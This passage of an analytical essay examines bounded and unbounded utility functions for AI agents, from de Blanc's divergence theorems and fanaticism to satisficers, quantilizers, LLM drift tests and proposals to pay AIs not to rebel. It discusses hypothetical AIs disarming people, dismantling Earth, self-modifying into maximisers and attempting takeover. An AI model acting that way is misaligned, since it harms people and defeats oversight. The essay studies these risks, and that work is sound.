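The proof compares how quickly utilities grow with how quickly probabilities shrink. Let B(x) be the largest result that any of the first x programs on the list gives for the untried input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that gives a result, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the data and whose utility is at least as large as that result. The hypotheses' probabilities have a computable lower limit, so their utilities exceed the reciprocal of that limit infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are therefore at least 1 in size, and the sum can't converge.

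*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the 2007 result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. This version assumes that utility depends on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family.

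A paperclip maximiser wants clips to exist, whether or not it sees them, so the 2009 theorem doesn't directly apply to it. De Blanc says his argument might extend to other kinds of utility function. It would probably extend to this one if the agent gave some probability to every computable world and a program could calculate how many clips each contained. Because a count is never negative, every plan would then have an infinite expected count, and the agent could not use expected utility to choose between making clips and melting them.

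De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including considering fewer hypotheses and using a utility function that no program can calculate. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Being certain of the cap is one way to consider fewer hypotheses, but the agent must give every world with more clips a probability of exactly zero. If it gave those worlds a combined probability of even one in a trillion, the sum would still diverge.

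### The argument that value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics rules out infinite value. They think new discoveries are unlikely to remove the limits, because science usually builds on earlier results and has tended to find stricter limits over time. Relativity, for example, forbids many kinds of motion that Newton's physics allowed. But they accept that their argument might be wrong, and that any chance of this would make expected value infinite and outweigh everything else.

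A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the chance that physics allows infinities was above 0.1%, and so too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways for that to be true. He also found it hard to accept staking everything on those possibilities and neglecting the enormous finite value that almost certainly exists. An agent with U(*n*) = *n* would not choose this way, though the attitude may be sensible for a person.

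Another commenter objected that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of us, so each choice would have infinite effects if it also determined what our copies did. Sandberg and Manheim answer arguments about distant regions by saying that only the difference a decision makes can matter. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, similarly find that many ways of extending ethics to an infinite universe let us ignore the parts we can't affect. Neither reply is decisive if the choices of distant copies count as effects of our own.

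### A formula for absolute preferences

An agent could also want one kind of object infinitely more than another. It might, for instance, prefer a single diamond to any number of clips. Sandberg and Manheim give a formula that is meant to represent such preferences with finite numbers. Suppose A is absolutely better than B, and B is absolutely better than C. If N_A, N_B and N_C are the numbers of each, and M is the largest number of any of them that could exist, they set

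U = N_C + N_B × (M + 1) + N_A × (M² + 1).

This scoring doesn't capture the preferences exactly, contrary to the paper's claim. If M is 10, each C is worth 1 point, each B is worth 11 and each A is worth 101. Ten of B then score 110 and beat one A, even though the preferences rank the A higher.

The same happens for any M, because M of each lower good score M² + 2M, which is more than M² + 1. The weight for A should be (M + 1)², or M² + 2M + 1. With M = 10, one A is then worth 121 points, one more than the other goods can score together. Decimal numbers work the same way, since 100 is one more than nine tens and nine ones.

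The original formula happens to work for lives, bananas and blueberries, because the galaxy has room for far fewer bananas than blueberries. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that the values can be finite. Manheim's LessWrong post repeats the claim that the formula captures the preferences exactly.

Even the corrected formula requires the agent to know M. As a commenter on *the upper limit of value* pointed out, if M turned out to be larger than expected, the agent would have to change its utility function to keep the same ranking. For example, if the weights were based on M = 10 but the world had room for eleven of B, those eleven would be worth as much as one A.

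The formula also gives the intended ranking only when outcomes are certain. A 10% chance of one A is worth 12.1 points, which is less than the 22 points for a guaranteed two of B. The formula therefore doesn't describe an agent that would give up any amount of B for the smallest chance of A. Sandberg and Manheim recognise that probabilities need a separate argument.

### Can the agent ignore small probabilities?

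Sandberg and Manheim give the example of Robert, who can take either $1 for certain or a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. If he chose the gamble and won, he would have trouble believing it. A bank statement showing the money could be a forgery or a mistake, and checking it twice would add little. Even if all the evidence he could gather favoured his having won by 10^50 to 1, the probability would still be far too low for him to believe it. They think it would be absurd for him to choose something he could never believe had happened.

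They conclude that a probability is too small to matter if no possible evidence could overcome it. As a generous limit on the strength of evidence, they use the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about 10 to the power of 4.3 × 10^122.

This limit is far too weak to help the clip-maker. In ordinary life, someone could overcome odds of 10^20 to 1 by correctly predicting 67 coin tosses in a row. So the clip-maker could not ignore a 10^−20 chance of making 10^100 clips. The argument stops probabilities from becoming arbitrarily small, but an agent that followed it could still give up almost certain success for a remote chance of making far more clips.

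Sandberg and Manheim also question whether expected value is the right guide to a single bet on the laws of physics. Someone who prefers $100 to a 60% chance of $200 might accept the gamble if they could repeat it many times, because their gains and losses would average out. Nobody can repeat a bet on which laws of physics are true. This is a reasonable objection for people who follow expected value because it works well on average, but the clip-maker follows it by definition, even for a choice it can make only once.

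### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any way of handling such gambles has an unattractive consequence. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but your chance of getting them is less than one in 10^21.

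There are three options for a theory of how to weigh a prize's size against its probability. A reckless theory gives up any guaranteed prize for a chance at a large enough one, however small the chance. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. A non-transitive theory allows A to beat B, and B to beat C, without A beating C. Beckstead and Thomas show that an expected value theory is reckless exactly when it puts no upper limit on the value of finite prizes, so U(*n*) = *n* is reckless.

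A cap that the clip-maker was certain of would still protect it from the devil. If it started with a ticket for one clip, it would reach 10^54 clips after 54 trades. One more trade would take it to the cap, and its ticket would still have about a 95% chance of working. It would refuse any further trades because they would lower its chance of winning without increasing the prize.

Ignoring small probabilities would protect the agent much less. Suppose it had no cap but ignored any probability below 10^−21. It would accept 48,330 trades before refusing one, and by then its ticket would be almost certain to fail. It would also be timid at that point, refusing a slight reduction in probability no matter how much the devil increased the prize.

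For people, recklessness seems a serious drawback of unbounded utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an older argument for bounded utility by the economist Robert Aumann, and describes it as very convincing. Aumann argued that if utility had no upper limit, then however poor the odds, some prize would be good enough for you to risk your long and happy life for it. Beckstead and Thomas add that, under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite prize, however small, is better than any certain finite prize.

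### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept these consequences anyway. What he calls fanaticism is nearly the same view that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Harris's *Summary* introduces the paper with a donor who has £1,500. One charity would use the money to distribute mosquito nets and probably save a life. The other wants to simulate brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If the possible benefit is large enough, a fanatic gives the money to the second charity.

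Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Someone who rejects it has to turn down trades that seem clearly good, including some that the devil offers. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their choices. In many cases, they must reject a ranking of gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

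His other objection is that their choices can depend on remote events that they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. For example, an agent might have the bounded utility function U(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* counts every clip ever made. Offered three more clips for certain or a coin toss for ten, it would take the three if no clips had been made before, but the toss if somebody had already made a hundred. It might therefore need to study history before it could decide. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this kind of argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

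An agent with U(*n*) = *n* doesn't have this problem. Past clips add the same amount to both options, so it takes the toss either way.

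## What changes when the agent's utility is bounded

Physics limits how many clips an agent can get, but not how many it wants. If new physics raised the cap, an agent with U(*n*) = *n* would value each extra clip as much as the earlier ones. A bounded utility function puts the limit in the agent's preferences, so utility levels off even if matter never runs out. A Pascal's mugger then can't make an offer worth more than the bound, however many clips he promises.

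### Targets and saturating curves

The simplest bounded function sets a target of K clips:

u(*n*) = min(*n*, K) / K

Here min(*n*, K) is the smaller of *n* and K, so utility rises linearly to 1 at *n* = K and then stays there. Below the target, the agent is no more cautious than one with U(*n*) = *n*. With a target of a million, it would give up 400,000 clips for a coin toss that gives a million or none.

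A saturating curve bends gradually instead:

u(*n*) = 1 − exp(−*n*/s)

The number s is the saturation scale, and exp(−*n*/s) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*n*/s. The first s clips bring the agent's utility to 63% of its upper limit of 1, and 3s clips bring it to 95%. Utility never reaches the limit, so every further clip adds a little more.

These functions depend only on how *n* compares with K or s, so whether the bound affects the agent's behaviour depends on how K or s compares with the object cap, here 6.7 × 10^54 one-gram clips. A target above the cap has no effect, because the agent never reaches the flat part of the curve. The table shows how an agent with a saturating curve values the Earth's 6 × 10^27 clips, the cap, and a coin toss that gives the cap or nothing.

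| Saturation scale, s | Utility of the Earth's clips | Utility of the cap | Certain clips worth as much as the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| 10^30 | 0.006 | 1 | 6.9 × 10^29 |
| 10^54 | 6 × 10^−27 | 0.999 | 6.9 × 10^53 |
| 10^55 | 6 × 10^−28 | 0.49 | 2.8 × 10^54 |
| 10^60 | 6 × 10^−33 | 7 × 10^−6 | 3.35 × 10^54 |

An agent with U(*n*) = *n* also values the toss at 3.35 × 10^54 clips. With s = 10^60, the two agents' valuations differ by two parts in a million, because the bounded agent's utility curve is almost straight over the possible range of *n*.

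Suppose an agent can have either 10^40 clips for certain or a 10^−10 chance of the cap. The gamble gives 6.7 × 10^44 clips on average, so the linear agent takes it. The agent with s = 10^30 chooses the certain clips, because their utility is almost exactly 1 and the gamble's is 10^−10.

A saturation scale far below the cap can still be dangerously high for anyone living on the Earth. Suppose the scale is 10^30 one-gram clips, which would weigh about half as much as Jupiter. The agent would get less than 1% of its possible utility from turning the whole Earth into clips, so its utility is practically linear in any choice about the Earth alone. It would need a much smaller s to be nearly satisfied without dismantling a planet. With s = 10^6, three tonnes of clips would give it 95% of its possible utility.

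Allowing clips of a thousand atoms raises the cap, which gives a linear agent more to aim for, but it reduces the matter needed by an agent with s fixed at 10^30. That many of these clips would weigh only 93,000 tonnes, about as much as a large aircraft carrier. The counting rule can have a similar effect. A standing stock of one-gram clips can't get near 10^60, but an agent that counts every clip ever made could reach 3 × 10^63 and would be almost completely satisfied long before then.

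The saturating curve also avoids Wilkinson's Egyptology problem. If *m* clips exist whatever the agent does, its utility is

u(*m* + *n*) = 1 − exp(−*m*/s) × exp(−*n*/s).

The existing clips shrink the gap between every option's expected utility and 1 by the same factor, so they can't change which option is best. An agent that already has 100s clips, and can't lose them, accepts exactly the same gambles for further clips as it did when it had none, so having nearly all its possible utility gives it no reason to stop.

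### The million-paperclip case

An agent with a fixed target could still have reason to keep working after reaching it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI whose goal was to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could never be quite certain it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memories might be false. Continuing to check would always have a slightly higher expected utility than stopping, and so would building more machinery to check with. *Superintelligence 12*, from a reading group's guide to the book, describes the same problem with a target of only ten clips.

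Suppose that after its first count, the agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has no clips at all. Its expected utility is then 0.999. Another check adds no clips by itself, but it might reveal the failure in time for the agent to put it right. If each check, including any repairs, reduces the remaining chance of failure to a tenth, then after *k* checks the expected utility is

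1 − 10^−(3 + *k*),

which rises with every check and never reaches 1.

Better checks probably need more equipment. Suppose the first check needs one kilogram of equipment and each later check needs ten times as much as the one before. The 26th check would need 10^25 kilograms, more than the mass of the Earth, and would raise the agent's expected utility by 9 × 10^−29. That gain is enough reason to run the check if the agent cares about nothing else. The agent could continue until the 53rd check, which would need more than all the ordinary matter within reach, so even an agent that wanted only a tonne of clips would be limited by the size of the reachable region.

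The outcome changes if the utility function penalises using matter. With a penalty of 10^−9 per kilogram, the penalty for the fourth check exceeds its benefit, so the agent stops after three, having used 111 kilograms. Even a penalty of 10^−30 per kilogram would stop it after 14 checks and about 10^13 kilograms, the mass of an asteroid two kilometres across.

The utility function doesn't have to include a penalty for further checks. In this example, the agent would skip the 26th check if there were a one in 10^20 chance that people would respond to the dismantling of the Earth by destroying the clips. Such a risk makes Bostrom's extreme outcome less likely than it first appears, but it doesn't protect people if the agent can take the matter without provoking anyone.

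A deadline would also help. If the goal is to have a million clips at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change how many there were. Before then, it still has as much reason to check as it would without a deadline. A designer could also have the agent stop once its expected utility reached a set level, such as 0.999999, which in the example would take three checks.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

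An agent that accepts any option above some threshold is a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may not remain one. In his example, the agent's utility is the number of clips, and it is satisfied when its expected utility reaches 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten clips, it has no reason to recount them or make more.

But a satisficer that can rewrite its own code could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the maximiser to work out how to get the clips. Armstrong reasoned that putting a maximiser in charge would produce at least as much expected utility as leaving a satisficer in charge, because a maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It might also be easier, since becoming a maximiser might take only a small change, while finding a plan to get the clips might be difficult.

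Commenters objected that a satisficer already expecting nine clips would have no need to change. This shows that the title is too strong, but it doesn't make the satisficer safe. A threshold determines which options are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will take. Becoming a maximiser may be one of the acceptable options, and whether the agent does so would then depend on how it breaks ties.

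One commenter pointed out that it matters where the limit is applied. Armstrong's satisficer in effect uses min(E[*n*], 9), where E[*n*] is the expected number of clips. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips gives an expected count of 10, so that gamble is acceptable to it. An agent that uses E[min(*n*, 9)] limits each outcome before averaging, so it values the same gamble at only 9 × 10^−100 and prefers nine certain clips. This second agent has a target utility function, and a maximiser that wanted as many clips as possible would be a bad replacement for it.

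Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally needs an expected nine clips and is about to play a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will choose the ten, which raises her expected number to nine.

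Other commenters noted that Sally could get the same result by choosing a complete strategy in advance and sticking to it. She would then act like a maximiser in this game without becoming one. Under E[min(*n*, 9)], she would have no reason to commit to a strategy or become a maximiser, because ten clips are worth no more to her than nine and her expected value is 8.5 whatever she does.

A satisficer could also cause trouble without altering itself. One commenter was more worried that it would build a maximising machine to gather resources, which would carry on after its maker was satisfied. Another expected satisficers to make modest demands, since trying to take over the world would arouse opposition. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again doesn't help, because the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold,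 so that it never received evidence that lowered its expected utility.

Quantilizers address the problem of ties by choosing at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed them as a safer alternative to maximisers in a paper that the institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Taylor's abstract gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

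A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions that its designers consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the original distribution. If a human factory manager has a one in a billion chance of building a runaway maximiser, a quantilizer based on that manager's actions with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance.

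A smaller *q* gives better expected results but less protection. The risk also accumulates across decisions, so a limit of one in ten million per decision allows an average of one disaster every ten million decisions. The guarantee also depends on how safe the original distribution is. If that distribution contains hardly any plans for converting planets, a quantilizer will rarely choose one, even if its utility function is unbounded.

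### What a bound costs

When a bounded agent has nearly all its possible utility, even a huge increase in the number of objects barely raises that utility. If the agent with s = 10^30 has 10^32 clips, its utility is only e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, below the maximum. It would refuse to exchange its clips for the full cap if there were even a one in 10^43 chance of ending up with none. Beckstead and Thomas would call this agent timid. Its timidity hardly matters for paperclips, but if the objects were happy lives, it would give up 10^22 times as many lives to avoid a minute risk.

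An agent in this position also has a reason to take drastic action against unlikely threats. Suppose it thinks there is a 10^−12 chance that people will destroy all its clips. Removing that threat would raise its expected utility by about 10^−12, which is more than 10^31 times what it could gain by making more clips. It might try to disarm people, or scatter the clips among many galaxies so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Attacking people would be worthwhile only if the attack was less likely than the original threat to get the clips destroyed.

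For quantities that can fall below zero, such as money or wellbeing, the saturating curve has an upper bound but no lower one. With a saturation scale of $100, a debt of $1,000 has a utility of 1 − e^10, or about −22,000, while no fortune has a utility above 1. The agent would turn down any fortune that came with a one in 20,000 chance of that debt. A mugger might therefore still be able to exploit the agent by threatening it with enormous losses, even though enormous rewards would no longer tempt it.

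### Tests on language models

Giving a language model a bounded goal doesn't ensure that it behaves accordingly. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four simple tasks. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps, and at each step the model chose how much to consume or harvest.

Both models usually kept one quantity near a target while it fluctuated at random. They had more trouble with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it raised the amount it added by 5 on most steps, until it was adding 325 at a time. The second quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target, although the model kept the first within a few units of its own.

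This is worse than an agent with a target utility function would do, even one that ignored costs. Such an agent gains nothing by overshooting, but the model in this task was supposed to avoid having too much as well as too little.

Another task offered two goods with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to balance them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved towards putting all ten units per step into the first good and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. The models did better when instructed to balance the goods, but one GPT-4o mini run with that instruction still ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. In the fourth task, harvesting a resource that regrows, GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

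Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble those of runaway optimisers. The explanations they suggest include that the models default to maximising when uncertain and that they start to copy their own recent actions. Copying seems at least as good an explanation as maximising for the run in which consumption rose by 5 at a time, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy pattern for a language model to continue.

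The paper illustrates the failures with selected runs and gives no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can understand a bounded goal and still drift away from it, but weak evidence that the model has an unbounded goal of its own.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have diminishing returns to resources such as money and computing power. An AI trained this way might still acquire an unintended goal, such as making paperclips, but it would prefer a small but likely payment to a less likely takeover of the universe.

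The paper recommends the utility function 1 − exp(−α*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is the saturating curve with s = 1/α. In the main example, α is 0.01, so s is $100. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it *x* dollars. Since winning the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, the AI cooperates if

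0.51 × [1 − exp(−*x*/100)] > 0.50,

which requires *x* to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394 and calculate that it is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. A linear agent with the same beliefs would want about 98% of everything it could gain by rebelling.

The saturation scale could be much larger and still be useful. With s = $1 million, the necessary offer is $3.94 million, but the AI is nearly risk-neutral over small sums. It values a certain $1,000 about as much as a 50% chance of $2,001. The scale can also be too small. An AI with s = $1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

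Payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the money than to succeed in a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this condition may not hold for extremely powerful systems. They hope that paying earlier, weaker systems could persuade them to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

They also consider whether an intelligent AI would reason its way out of these preferences. They agree that choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe is unwise, but the choice is consistent with the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody could exploit the AI through a series of trades that each looked good to it. The person in Sandberg and Manheim's example might accept a gamble if they could repeat it, but an AI with this utility function that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set.

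Catastrophes are a more serious problem. An AI whose only goal was human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill say it might even try to cause human extinction to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI that maximises welfare without other constraints.

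Payments could make such refusals less common because the AI could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad. The paper argues that the AI would value this almost as much as preventing one. If the AI were 90% sure that it could receive and spend its payment during a catastrophe, it would expect only a tenth of catastrophes to go unmitigated. It would then obey instructions that made catastrophes up to about ten times as likely. To obey an instruction that made them a thousand times as likely, it would have to be 99.9% sure.

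Developers would also have to train the AI on small gambles and hope that it made similar choices when the stakes were enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Before training, the model chose the safe option in 2.45% of questions with astronomical stakes. After low-stakes training, the rate rose to 46%, 65% or 67%, depending on the method. Larger and smaller Qwen models and models from two other families showed similar effects.

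That is a large improvement, given that the test stakes were up to 98 orders of magnitude higher than in training. But even with the best of those three methods, the model still chose the risky option about a third of the time. The tests were also written questions, and a system with a real opportunity to take over might behave differently.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether risk aversion would remove useful warnings, since an AI might rebel only when it was strong enough to win. The reply was that an AI could provide similar evidence by revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage of a failed takeover. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had made a deal. The commenter also suspected that developers would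 keep retraining an openly misaligned model until it stopped accepting deals, instead of putting it to work.

Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes a related proposal that doesn't require training an AI to be risk-averse. Some unintended preferences may take few resources to satisfy, such as a desire for a high score from the program that grades the AI's work. Developers could give the AI a high score on every task unless they caught it trying to undermine their control, and add a small bonus for good work to keep it from becoming lazy.

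If developers satisfied an AI's easily satisfied goals, it would have little to gain from a risky rebellion, provided it had no more ambitious goals. Mallen considers an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, the ambitious part could determine almost everything the AI does, although the AI would still have a strong reason to avoid getting caught.

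Finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest obstacle. Mallen tried the procedure twice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one attempt, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused to choose.
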